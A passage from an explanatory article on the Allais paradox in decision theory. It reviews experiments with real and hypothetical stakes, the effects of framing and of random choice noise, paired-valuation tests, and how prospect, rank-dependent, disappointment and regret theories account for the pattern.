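| Low, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| High, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |

If people followed expected utility theory, the two shares in each row would be equal, apart from chance. They differed reliably in every row, and with real pay the gap more than doubled when the stakes rose.

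The last column shows the share of people with the Allais pattern minus the share with the reverse pattern, not the share with the Allais pattern alone. Everyone who takes A* shows either the Allais pattern or a consistent preference for safety, and everyone who takes C* shows either the reverse pattern or the same consistent preference, so subtracting the C* share from the A* share cancels out the consistently cautious people. In the group with high hypothetical stakes, 38.4% showed the Allais pattern and 7.5% showed the reverse, and the difference matches the figure in the column. For the group with high real stakes, we know only that between 24% and 56% would have shown the Allais pattern if they had answered both questions.

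The experiment is evidence against the claim that large incentives make the paradox disappear. But the larger gap at higher stakes does not prove that high stakes make people's underlying preferences less consistent. When only $4 was at stake, 85% of participants gambled even in the first pair, so the gap could not have exceeded 15 points. Higher stakes made people more cautious overall, so a preference for certainty could produce a larger gap.

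### Why each paid participant made only one choice

Researchers often ask people to make many choices and then pay out on only one, picked at random. This saves money and gives people a reason to take every question seriously. In a test of the Allais paradox, however, it can remove the certainty the experimenter wants to study, because a "sure" prize is paid only if its question is picked.

Suppose a participant answers both million-dollar questions and a coin toss decides which answer counts. If she has already settled on D* in the second pair, which fails 90% of the time, her overall chance of ending up with nothing is 45% if she chooses A* in the first pair and 45.5% if she chooses B*. Neither choice guarantees her any money, so even someone who strongly values a guarantee has little reason to prefer A*. Adding more questions makes each sure sum less likely to be paid. Gneezy and colleagues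 cite an experiment that paid one in five participants for one of 42 decisions, so each "sure" sum had a 1 in 210 chance of being paid.

The method would be harmless if everyone obeyed the independence axiom, because the coin toss mixes A* and B* with the same third lottery. But an experimenter who relies on this is assuming the axiom the experiment is meant to test. The method would also work if people considered each question on its own and ignored the payment rule, but that needs separate evidence.

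### Can hypothetical choices stand in for real ones?

Critics of hypothetical questions argue that people need a reason to think carefully and answer truthfully. Kahneman and Tversky replied that people often know how they would act and have no special reason to hide it. They also argued that laboratory gambles for small sums are too contrived to support general conclusions. Few researchers can afford to pay large prizes, so they must often choose between large hypothetical prizes and small real ones.

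Gneezy and colleagues favour hypothetical prizes as a guide to behaviour when the stakes are high. In both pairs of gambles, the share of cautious choices with high real stakes was closer to the share with high hypothetical stakes than to the share with low real stakes. The gap in that share between the two pairs is weaker evidence. The gap with high hypothetical stakes differed from the gap with high real stakes by 6.7 percentage points, and the gap with low real stakes differed from it by 14.4 points, but the experiment was too small to show that the first difference is really smaller than the second.

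Fitzgerald, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues that recent comparisons of real and hypothetical pay do not justify giving up real pay. Even if hypothetical pay leaves people's average answers unchanged, it may still distort the effect of an experimental treatment on them. In Nairobi, raising the stakes widened the gap between the two pairs by about 14 points whether or not the money was real, but it raised the share choosing A* by 41 points with real money and only 20 with hypothetical money. The students underestimated how cautious they would be with large sums and overestimated how cautious they would be with small ones. Hypothetical questions therefore seem to predict fairly well whether the Allais pattern appears at high stakes, but they seem to predict poorly how much risk people will take.

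### Describing the same gamble in stages or pieces

Kahneman and Tversky showed in 1979 that describing C and D differently can reverse which one most people choose. They told 141 respondents about a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Respondents had to choose before the game began whether the second stage would give them 3,000 pounds for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. The overall chances were the same as in C and D, but 78% chose the safer option, more than twice the share that had chosen C and almost the same as the share that had chosen A.

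The respondents apparently ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options. Their staged choices followed the reasoning behind the independence axiom, so the failure was in the reduction assumption. If people usually ignore a shared first stage, paying for one choice at random may be less of a problem than Gneezy and colleagues fear, because the random draw is also a shared first stage.

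The million-dollar choices show a similar effect. In the economist John Conlisk's data, which Blavatskyy and colleagues include, 44% of 236 people showed the Allais pattern when the options appeared in the usual form. When the gambles were described in three steps, only 11% of 212 people did, and 17% showed the reverse. Across all the common consequence experiments, presenting the options as plain lists of probabilities adds an estimated 13.5 percentage points to the Allais pattern, compared with presenting them in stages or as frequencies. In the common ratio data, plain lists add about 21 points compared with stages. But the gap still appeared when Gneezy and colleagues presented the chances as frequencies, using numbers of balls with prizes written on them.

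Splitting one outcome into several can also remove the paradox. In Weber's study, the safer option in the second pair normally offered an 11% chance of $25,000. In the first split version, students saw this as a 10% chance of $25,000 and a separate 1% chance of $25,000, and the riskier option's 90% chance of nothing was split into 1% and 89%. This matches the layout of the table of 100 tickets and makes the shared 89% chance of nothing obvious. The average difference between a student's tipping points in the two pairs fell from about $14,900 to about $2,500, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

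To test whether people reason correctly once they can see what the options share, Weber split the outcomes in a way that hid the shared part. The 11% chance became 5% and 6%, and the 90% chance of nothing became two chances of 45%. The effect still disappeared, and the average difference was slightly negative, so seeing the shared part can't be the whole explanation. Weber suggests that people may like an option that lists more ways to win and dislike one that lists more ways to lose. If so, splitting makes their choices look consistent without improving their reasoning.

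### Playing many times, and learning

A gamble that looks alarming when played once may look sensible if it will be played a hundred times. For example, someone might choose between $60 for sure and an 80% chance of $100. Over 100 plays, the sure option pays $6,000, while the gamble pays $8,000 on average and has only about one chance in a million of paying less than $6,000. In early experiments, common ratio effects vanished when participants made one choice that would apply to five, ten or a hundred plays.

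In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) tried to build on that finding but could not reproduce it. In seven studies with 2,391 participants, they compared choices for a single play with choices for 10 or 100 plays, using the $60 problem among others. Multiple plays reduced the common ratio effect on average but did not eliminate it, even when the researchers prompted participants to think about the long run. When participants answered both questions, the Allais pattern was almost always still the most common combination of answers. Participants who understood the long-run payoffs were not reliably less prone to the effect.

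Making one choice for many plays is different from choosing repeatedly, which Kuilen and Wakker (2006) studied in *Learning in the Allais paradox* with a series of fifteen common ratio choices. Choices moved towards expected utility when participants saw the outcome of each choice and could learn from both thought and experience, and less so when they saw no outcomes and could only think. Professional experience may have a similar effect. In an experiment with real prizes of up to about $12, 43% of 30 students showed the Allais pattern, compared with 13% of 54 professional traders. Another 17% of the traders showed the reverse pattern.

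### How common is the pattern?

The fairest way to compare hypothetical and real prizes is across experiments with the same design. Blavatskyy and colleagues list many experiments that used exactly the odds of the million-dollar choices, with a top prize five times the middle one and the options stated as plain probabilities. When the prizes were hypothetical millions, between 29% and 63% of participants showed the Allais pattern, and between 3% and 16% showed the reverse. When the prizes were small and real, between 4% and 19% showed the Allais pattern, and between 0% and 7% showed the reverse. At least 24% of the Nairobi students, whose real prizes were worth months of income, would have shown the Allais pattern, which is more than with small real prizes and possibly as high as with hypothetical millions, or higher. Random error could account for some of the answers in any of these experiments.

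These figures do not support a single rate for people in general. When the prizes are hypothetical fortunes, it is safe to say that a large minority of people show the Allais pattern and far fewer show the reverse. In some groups of students, most people chose A* and D*, but in the Dutch panel about a third did.

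## Could random error produce the pattern?

People often choose differently when they face the same problem twice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices between lotteries eleven times. In the twelve choices that tested for the Allais pattern, students gave the same answer all eleven times in only 42% of cases, and every student changed their answer at least once. This random variation, called choice noise, can make more people choose A than C even if everyone's underlying preferences satisfy expected utility theory.

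### How noise can imitate the paradox

Suppose a person prefers A to B but judges lotteries imprecisely. A common model adds a random error to the expected utility of each lottery, and she picks whichever total is larger. With one standard choice of error distribution, the logistic model, she takes A with probability

P(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ),

where g is the gap between the expected utilities of A and B, measured in units of noise. If g is 2, she takes A 88% of the time. C and D offer the same prizes at a quarter of the probability, so the gap between them is only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and she takes C 62% of the time.

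If her errors in the two choices are independent, she shows the Allais pattern with probability 0.88 × 0.38, or about 33%, and the reverse pattern with probability 0.12 × 0.62, or about 7%. An experimenter who tested a thousand people like her would find a strong common ratio effect, although all of them prefer A to B and C to D.

The same noise produces the opposite result in people who prefer B. If the gap is 2 units in B's favour, 12% choose A and 38% choose C, so the reverse pattern is more common. So this kind of noise produces the Allais pattern more often than its reverse when the prizes lead most people to prefer A. This may partly explain why the effect appears more often when the middle prize is close to the top one.

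Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace the argument to several earlier papers, including Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) and Loomes (2005). The argument relies on people making more errors when the things they compare are nearly equal, which psychologists have observed since the nineteenth century.

The argument does not carry over directly to the million-dollar choices. Replacing the shared 89% chance of $1 million with nothing lowers the expected utility of both options by the same amount, so the difference between the options is 0.11u₁ − 0.10u₅ in both pairs. If errors were the same size in both pairs, equal shares of people would choose A* and C*. Random error could explain unequal shares only if people made larger errors in one pair than in the other. They might, since a sure sum is easier to evaluate than a lottery, but this is an extra assumption.

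### Asking for tipping points

To get around the problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, replaced choices with valuations. Applied to the $3,000 choices, their method would ask a participant for two amounts:

1. the sure sum that is exactly as good as B, an 80% chance of $4,000
2. the prize that, at a 25% chance, is exactly as good as D, a 20% chance of $4,000

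An expected utility maximiser gives the same answer in both tasks, which is $2,560 for the person with square root utility. Someone who puts extra weight on certainty would accept a smaller amount in the first task than in the second. Noise makes both answers imprecise, but if it pushes the first answer above the second as often as below it, it cannot make either answer tend to be higher.

The researchers recruited 900 people online. In half the tasks, the top prize was $30 and participants worked through a list of rising amounts until they switched from the lottery to the alternative. In the other half, the smaller prize stayed fixed and the top prize varied. The chance of winning the top prize in the first pair ranged from 10% to 90%, and the scaling factor was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference, meaning an underlying preference that would produce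 the Allais pattern even without noise.

The detailed results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. In the online appendix to an earlier version of the paper, McGranaghan and colleagues (2022) list 30 comparisons between paired valuations. Reliably more participants leaned towards the Allais pattern in five of them and towards the reverse pattern in eleven. The other fourteen showed no reliable difference. However, participants leaned towards the Allais pattern in both kinds of task at the odds closest to those of the $3,000 choices, where an 80% chance was multiplied by 0.2. The split was 140 to 104 when the smaller prize varied and 174 to 79 when the top prize varied. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general common ratio preference, but not against one at odds close to those of the $3,000 choices.

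The same participants also made ordinary paired choices, and the results depended heavily on the prizes. In one problem, they chose between $20 for sure and an 80% chance of $30, and then between the same prizes with the chances multiplied by 0.4. Of the 67 people who answered, 40% showed the Allais pattern and 8% showed the reverse. In another, they chose between $5 for sure and a 50% chance of $30, and then between the same prizes with the chances multiplied by 0.6. Only 5% of 77 people showed the Allais pattern, while 22% showed the reverse.

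A further check suggests that noise contributed to these results. Someone whose tipping points are $18 in the first pair and $22 in the second would, without noise, show the Allais pattern whenever the smaller prize is between those amounts, so she would show it at $21 just as she would at $19. With noise, she would show it more often at $21, because she is more likely to prefer the safer option at the higher prize and errors affect her choices more in the second pair. The researchers found this imbalance between higher and lower prizes. But participants whose valuations leaned towards the Allais pattern also showed it more often in their choices, so noise did not explain all the differences between people.

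### Noise in the lottery or in the utility function

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the argument depends on what the random error affects. The logistic example adds an error to each lottery as a whole. Suppose instead that a person's utility function varies from one occasion to the next, perhaps because she feels more cautious on some days than on others. On any occasion, she takes A if u($3,000) is greater than 0.8u($4,000), and she takes C under the same condition. If her utility function varies in the same way for both problems, she must choose A and C equally often, so a reliable difference between the two shares would contradict the theory.

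Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider this the better way to combine expected utility with noise because the person obeys the independence axiom on every occasion, whereas she almost never does when errors are added to whole lotteries. In their example, she chooses between $10 for sure, which has utility 8, and a 90% chance of $30, which has expected utility 10.8. If the error on each lottery lies between −1 and 1, the errors can't close the gap of 2.8, so she never takes the $10. When both chances are divided by four, the gap shrinks to 0.7 and she chooses the chance of $10 21% of the time. Errors of this kind can even lead someone to choose an 80% chance of $4,000 over an 85% chance of the same amount.

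These are good reasons to doubt that the first model represents expected utility theory faithfully, but they do not show that people's errors take the second form. Someone who misreads a probability or chooses carelessly may well take a dominated lottery, which a varying utility function cannot explain. Real choices could easily contain both kinds of noise.

### Can valuations mislead too?

Conclusions from valuation tasks also depend on assumptions about noise. Suppose the person with square root utility makes an error of +3 or −3 utility units, each equally likely, when she compares the gambles in each task. In the first task, she reports about $2,872 or $2,265, which average $2,569. In the second, all the probabilities are a quarter as large, so the same error changes her answer four times as much. She reports about $3,918 or $1,490, which average $2,704. Comparing the averages would suggest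 a common ratio preference that she does not have.

McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledged this problem, but it is unlikely to explain their result. For a risk-averse person with this kind of noise, the bias makes a common ratio preference easier to find. Yet in 12 of the 15 comparisons with the top prize fixed at $30, the average difference was in the opposite direction.

They relied mainly on a sign test, which asks only which of a participant's two valuations is larger. It gives the right answer in the example, because the second valuation is higher exactly half the time. But it can fail if the errors in the two tasks are related. Suppose that each error is equally likely to be −$1, $0 or +$1, but that they always come in one of three combinations:

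| Error in the first task | Error in the second task | Larger valuation |
|---|---|---|
| −$1 | $0 | second |
| $0 | +$1 | second |
| +$1 | −$1 | first |

Each error is symmetric around zero, yet the second valuation is larger two thirds of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that an expected utility maximiser can produce any split if the errors are related in the right way. They show only that this is possible, and offer no evidence that people's errors are related in that way.

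Separate evidence suggests that valuation errors are not neutral. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries in four formats. One pair was a 16% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $24. Most participants valued the safer lottery more highly when they stated each lottery's worth as a 20% chance of some amount of money, but the riskier one when they stated it as some chance of winning $30. Across all the pairs, each format produced a different set of majority rankings. If people have stable preferences, random errors that average out should not make these rankings depend on the format.

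Even so, Shubatt and Yang defend the paired valuation design. In their model, valuations drift towards amounts that are hard to compare with the lottery. The two tasks in each pair are equally hard in this respect, so valuations drift equally in both and the difference between the answers is still informative. This objection therefore doesn't undermine the 2024 result if their model of the errors is right.

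### Does the majority change sides?

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter way to analyse choices. They distinguish two versions of the paired choice test:

- The weak paired choice test rejects expected utility theory if the share choosing A differs from the share choosing C.
- The strong paired choice test rejects it only if the majority prefers the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other.

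In the logistic example, 88% choose A and 62% choose C, so the weak test rejects the theory and the strong test does not. The strong test works here because shrinking the utility gap moves the share towards 50% but never past it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this test remains valid in many noise models, including those where the utility function varies or errors are added to whole lotteries. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents fail the strong test, since 80% chose A and 35% chose C.

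The strong test finds the common ratio effect in 41% of the 143 common ratio experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues compiled, and the reverse in 7%. In 79% of the experiments, a larger share of people chose the safer option in the first pair than in the second. The 41% counts every experiment in which the observed majority changed sides, even if the change was small enough to be due to chance. In the 2024 choice data, the strong test finds the effect in 10% of experiments and the reverse in another 10%.

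Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of this contrast to the choice of prizes and probabilities. Earlier researchers usually set the sure sum at 75% to 100% of the gamble's expected value (it is 94% in the $3,000 choices). The 2024 experiment covered a much wider range. As Weber's tipping points illustrate, prizes in the wrong range can hide a conflict with the theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who reweights probabilities enough to violate the theory. She showed the Allais pattern in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, or 10.5%.

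This argument doesn't explain why the reverse pattern was just as common in the 2024 data. It also doesn't apply to the valuations, which identify each person's tipping points, wherever they fall.

The strong test is also less reliable when the data come from many people who each choose once. Suppose that two thirds of a group prefer A by 2 noise units, as in the logistic example, and the other third prefer B by 20 units. Everyone maximises expected utility with the same kind of noise. The first group makes nearly all the safe choices, so about 59% of people choose A but only 42% choose C, and the majority switches from the safe option to the risky one even though nobody's underlying preference changes.

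McGranaghan and colleagues made a more general version of this objection. If we assume only that each person takes her preferred option at least half the time, a group in which 80% choose A could have as few as 30% choosing C without anyone's preferences violating the theory. Even Kahneman and Tversky's result falls within that range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a standard this lenient could hardly ever detect a violation. In their 10,000 simulated experiments on people who reweight probabilities, the lenient standard rejected expected utility theory 3 times, while the strong test rejected it 9,727 times. The simulations show that the lenient standard is nearly useless as a test, but they don't rule out the possibility that random error of this kind produced the pattern.

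### Repeating the choices with the same people

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues repeated each choice eleven times because data on individuals can separate noise from differences between people. They also recorded how long each choice took, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. They infer that a student prefers A to B if, for every time limit, she chose A within that limit at least as often as she chose B. When this condition holds, all models within a broad class that fit her choices and response times imply that she prefers A, whatever her utility function or the distribution of her errors. When it fails, they draw no conclusion.

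The method identified a preference in 89% of cases. The table covers students whose preferences it could identify in both pairs of a problem.

| Problem | Prefer riskier option in first pair | Prefer riskier option in second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, set 1 | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio, set 2 | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio, set 3 | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence, set 1 | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence, set 2 | 33% | 31% |
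| Common consequence, set 3 | 34% | 53% |

The common ratio effect was large in all three sets, while the common consequence effect was smaller and appeared in two sets. Because the method identifies each student's preferences separately, a mixture of cautious and bold students cannot produce these differences. This is the strongest evidence that noise alone does not explain the paradox. However, it comes from a small group of students who played for modest sums, and it covers only three sets of common ratio choices, so it does not contradict the 2024 finding that the preference is not general.

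### Choices, prices and happiness ratings

If people had one stable preference and expressed it with random error, different ways of asking about it should reveal the same preference. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, tested this with the $3,000 choices, using hypothetical money. They asked 158 students to choose between the options in each pair, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each option, and to rate each option on a scale from a sad face to a happy one. The table shows which options students chose, priced higher or rated higher. When choosing, half of the students could say they were indifferent, and about half of the students had a rating scale fine enough to avoid most ties.

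| Task | Students | A and C | B and D | A and D (Allais) | B and C (reverse) | Any tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, no indifference option | 79 | 28 | 7 | 42 | 2 | n/a |
| Choice, with indifference option | 79 | 25 | 5 | 33 | 2 | 14 |
| Happiness, fine scale | 74 | 57 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Selling price | 158 | 19 | 45 | 22 | 14 | 58 |

The Allais pattern was the most common answer in the choice tasks. In the happiness ratings, most students favoured the safer option both times. Among those who priced the options without ties, the most common pattern was to favour the riskier option both times, and the median price of every option equalled its expected value. None of the 158 students showed the Allais pattern in all three tasks.

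About a third of the students gave implausible prices, either pricing a sure $3,000 at something other than $3,000 or pricing at least one option at zero. Leaving these students out barely changed the results. Students also saw the options side by side when choosing but one at a time when pricing or rating, so the tasks differed in more than the type of answer. Comparing options directly may contribute to the paradox. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reports that the common ratio effect may result largely from choosing between pairs of options, since preferences differ systematically when people rank options instead. Other violations of expected utility theory persisted in the rankings.

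Random error around a single preference does not easily explain three different majorities. People seem to weigh chances and prizes differently depending on the task, so a valuation task is not simply a more accurate measure of the preference behind a choice. The 2024 valuations showed no general effect, while many choice experiments did show one, and both results may be real.

### What remains in dispute

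Both sides accept that a difference between two choice shares is evidence against expected utility theory only under some assumption about noise. They also agree that the prizes and probabilities used can make the common ratio effect appear or disappear. They disagree about which model of noise is right, and about whether choices or valuations give the better test.

For odds like those of the $3,000 choices, the repeated choices and the nearest valuations both suggest that many people's preferences really do follow the Allais pattern, though noise can exaggerate it. Across the wider range of odds, preferences show little sign of a uniform tendency. McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 study of the two effects has since mapped how these preferences vary with the odds.

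## Which theories of preference allow these choices?

If some people really prefer A to B and D to C, an accurate theory of their preferences has to give up at least one axiom of expected utility. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, noted that the rival theories already numbered well into double figures. Most of them still give each lottery a score and assume that people pick the higher one, but they use different formulas, based on different explanations of why a sure $3,000 is so attractive.

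### Prospect theory in its first version

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) makes two changes to the expected utility formula. First, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, so a value function v of gains and losses replaces the utility of total wealth. Second, people do not multiply values by probabilities. A probability weighting function w turns each stated probability into a decision weight, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. A lottery that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing scores

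V = w(p)·v(x) + w(q)·v(y).

In the $3,000 choices, a person prefers A to B if v($3,000) > w(0.8)·v($4,000), and D to C if w(0.2)·v($4,000) > w(0.25)·v($3,000). She shows the Allais pattern if both hold, that is, if

w(0.8) < v($3,000)/v($4,000) < w(0.2)/w(0.25).

Under expected utility theory, both ends of this range equal 0.8, so no value fits between them. A gap opens between the two ends if people underweight an 80% chance and give 20% and 25% chances nearly the same weight. In the million-dollar choices, the same steps show that the Allais pattern requires w(0.11) + w(0.89) < 1, meaning that the weights of an 11% chance and an 89% chance add up to less than the weight of certainty.

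The formula has a serious flaw, because it can favour a lottery that another one dominates. Suppose that w(0.4) = 0.37 and w(0.8) = 0.61, which are close to later estimates, and that v is simply the number of dollars. An 80% chance of $100 scores 61. A lottery with a 40% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of $99 scores 0.37 × 199, or about 74, even though the chance of winning is the same and the prize is sometimes a dollar smaller. Peter Fishburn pointed out in 1978 that every formula of this type conflicts with stochastic dominance unless the weights equal the probabilities. According to Starmer, economists came to regard this as a fatal objection.

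Kahneman and Tversky's answer was that people first edit the options, using rules of thumb to simplify them and discarding any option that is obviously worse than another. But this editing can make preferences circular, which violates transitivity. By the formula, the person in the example prefers the lottery with the $99 prize to a sure $65, and a sure $65 to the 80% chance of $100. But if she compares the two lotteries directly, she notices the dominance and takes the 80% chance of $100.

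### Quiggin's repair and cumulative prospect theory

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin found a way to weight probabilities without violating dominance. His theory, now called rank-dependent utility, applies the weighting function to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For three outcomes, from the worst, x₁, to the best, x₃, the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) becomes

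V = v(x₁) + w(p₂ + p₃)·[v(x₂) − v(x₁)] + w(p₃)·[v(x₃) − v(x₂)].

The person starts with the value of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, she adds the increase in value over the one below it, multiplied by the weight of her chance of doing at least that well. A lottery that dominates another gives her at least as good a chance of reaching each level, so it can't score lower. In the example, the first $99 now gets the weight of an 80% chance and only the last dollar gets the weight of a 40% chance, so the lottery with the $99 prize scores slightly less than the 80% chance of $100.

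Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, adopted this repair and called the result cumulative prospect theory. The theory applies the rank-dependent formula separately to gains and losses. They also explained the shape of the weighting function psychologically. People notice changes most near a boundary, and probability has two, impossibility and certainty. Raising a chance of winning from 90% to 100%, or from 0% to 10%, therefore matters more to people than raising it from 30% to 40%, so the curve is steep at both ends and shallow in the middle.

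Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that, with this repair, the theory can no longer explain why people sometimes choose a dominated option when the dominance is hard to see. For the same reason, it can't explain Weber's finding that splitting an outcome changes people's choices. An 11% chance of a prize has the same rank-dependent value whether a list shows it as one entry or as separate chances of 5% and 6%. The 1979 formula, with the weights that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated, gives the two entries a combined weight of 0.28 and the single entry a weight of 0.20.

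To estimate the functions, Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure sums, all hypothetical, with amounts of up to $400. They fitted the forms

v(x) = x^α for gains, and w(p) = p^γ/[p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

The median student had α = 0.88, which makes the value function only slightly curved, and γ = 0.61, which produces the following weights:

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 11% | 20% | 25% | 80% | 99% |
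|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.195 | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.607 | 0.912 |

With these numbers, v($3,000) is about 1,148 and v($4,000) is about 1,478. The options then score as follows, with rounding only at the end:

| Option | Weight × value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 1,148 | 1,148 |
| B | 0.607 × 1,478 | 898 |
| C | 0.291 × 1,148 | 334 |
| D | 0.261 × 1,478 | 386 |

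The theory predicts A and D. This prediction holds whenever v($3,000)/v($4,000) is between 0.607 and 0.897, and here it is 0.776. The theory also predicts a large gap in a paired valuation task. This person finds B exactly as good as a sure $2,270, and D exactly as good as a 25% chance of about $3,535.

The median parameters for losses (0.88 again for value, and 0.69 for weighting) correctly predict the reverse pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found when they turned the gains in these choices into losses. The median parameters do less well on another of the 1979 problems, where the theory slightly favours a 45% chance of winning 6,000 pounds over a 90% chance of winning 3,000, but most respondents preferred the 90% chance.

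### Why the million-dollar choices are harder to fit

Write v(1) and v(5) for the values of $1 million and $5 million. Gneezy and colleagues derive the conditions under which a rank-dependent person shows the Allais pattern. She prefers A* to B* if

v(5)/v(1) < 1 + [1 − w(0.99)]/w(0.10),

and D* to C* if

v(5)/v(1) > w(0.11)/w(0.10).

With the 1992 weighting function, the first limit is about 1.47 and the second about 1.05, so $5 million must be worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to her as $1 million. But with the 1992 value function, it is worth 5^0.88, or about 4.12, times as much. If we set v(1) at 1, A* scores 1 and B* 1.49, while C* scores 0.20 and D* 0.77. Cumulative prospect theory with its standard parameters therefore predicts B* and D*, so it does not reproduce the most famous version of the paradox.

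The weighting function does favor the Allais choices. It gives a weight of 0.088 to the last percentage point before certainty, which B* gives up, but only 0.009 to the step from 10% to 11%, which separates the chances of winning in D* and C*. Someone with this weighting function dislikes the 1% risk in B* about ten times as much as she would dislike the same change near the bottom of the scale. But B* also offers a chance at a prize she values four times as much, which more than makes up for the risk.

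With this weighting function, no single exponent can produce the Allais pattern in both sets of choices. If the value function were more sharply curved, with an exponent below about 0.24, she would prefer A*. But v($3,000)/v($4,000) would then be at least 0.93, which is above the upper limit of 0.897, so she would choose C over D.

The difficulty comes from the power function. Under it, multiplying a prize by five always multiplies its value by 4.12, whether the prize goes from $1 to $5 or from $1 million to $5 million. The theory therefore predicts the same choice at any stakes, but the students in Nairobi chose A* far more often when the real prizes were a hundred times larger. Gneezy and colleagues argue that to fit this result, v(5x)/v(x) must fall as x rises, which means that a fivefold increase in a prize must matter less when the prize is already large.

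A value function that levels off has this property. Take v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/500,000), with x in dollars. For prizes of a few thousand dollars it is almost a straight line, so v($3,000)/v($4,000) is 0.75 and the person chooses A and D. For the larger prizes, v($5 million)/v($1 million) is 1.16, so she chooses A* and D*. With prizes of $5 and $25 at the same odds, v($25)/v($5) is almost exactly 5, so she chooses B* and D*. If the top prize is always five times the middle one, she shows the Allais pattern only when the middle prize is between about $560,000 and $1.54 million. Above that, she chooses A* and C*, because the larger prize adds almost no value. The Nairobi students would presumably reach both thresholds at far smaller sums.

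Rank-dependent utility therefore allows both versions of the paradox and the effect of stakes, but only if its value function levels off. Tversky and Kahneman had no evidence about sums of this size, so their estimates neither support nor rule out such a function.

### Disappointment

Another explanation is that people choose A because a sure $3,000 can't disappoint them. Someone who takes B and wins nothing goes without the money and is also disappointed, because they expected some. David Bell in 1985, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in 1986, published a version of this theory in which people compare each outcome with the utility they expected and try to avoid falling far short of it.

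In 1991, the economist Faruk Gul proposed a simpler theory called disappointment aversion. An outcome is disappointing if it is worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent, and elating if it is better. The person multiplies the probability of every disappointing outcome by 1 + β, rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary expected utility theory, while setting it to 1 doubles the weight of disappointing outcomes relative to elating ones.

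Take someone with β = 1 whose utility is simply the number of dollars she wins. In B, C and D, winning nothing is the disappointing outcome. She values B at

(0.8 × 4,000)/(0.8 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 2,667,

which is less than the sure 3,000. By the same method, C is worth 750/1.75, or about 429, and D is worth 800/1.8, or about 444. She chooses A and D. Doubling the weight of failure makes a big difference to B, where failure has a 20% chance and A avoids it completely. It makes hardly any difference between C and D, since both options will probably fail.

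For the million-dollar choices, Gneezy and colleagues' condition for the Allais pattern is equivalent to

1.1 × (100 + 90β)/(100 + 89β) < u(5)/u(1) < (11 + β)/10.

When β is 0, both limits are 1.1 and the pattern is impossible. When β is 1, the limits are about 1.106 and 1.2, so the pattern appears only if the person values $5 million about 10.6% to 20% more than $1 million. This range is narrower than under rank-dependent utility because B* has only a 1% risk of nothing, and doubling the weight on that 1% adds little. Someone with square root utility, for whom $5 million is worth 2.24 times as much as $1 million, would prefer A* only if disappointing outcomes counted more than twelve times as much as elating ones. Like rank-dependent utility, the theory can explain the effect of stakes if β stays fixed and u(5x)/u(x) falls as the prizes grow.

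### Regret

Disappointment comes from comparing an outcome with what else the same lottery might have paid. Regret comes from comparing it with what the rejected option would have paid. In regret theory, which Bell and the team of Loomes and Sugden published separately in 1982, the value of an option depends on the alternative. A person prefers f to g if

Σ P(s)·Ψ(f(s), g(s)) > 0,

where the sum runs over all the ways that chance could turn out, and Ψ(x, y) measures the net advantage of getting x when the other option would have paid y. She is regret averse if large differences count more than in proportion, so that for three outcomes x, y and z, from best to worst, Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). If the two sides were always equal, she would maximise expected utility.

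Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply a version of Bell's formula to the $3,000 choices. A person who receives y dollars when the other option would have paid z has utility

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)).

If y is larger than z, she gains at most one extra unit from rejoicing, but if y is smaller, her regret grows very quickly with the difference. Koch and colleagues report that the formula produces the Allais pattern, for example, when λ is 0.003 or more. When λ is 0.003, missing out on $3,000 produces about 8,100 units of regret, and missing out on $4,000 produces about 163,000.

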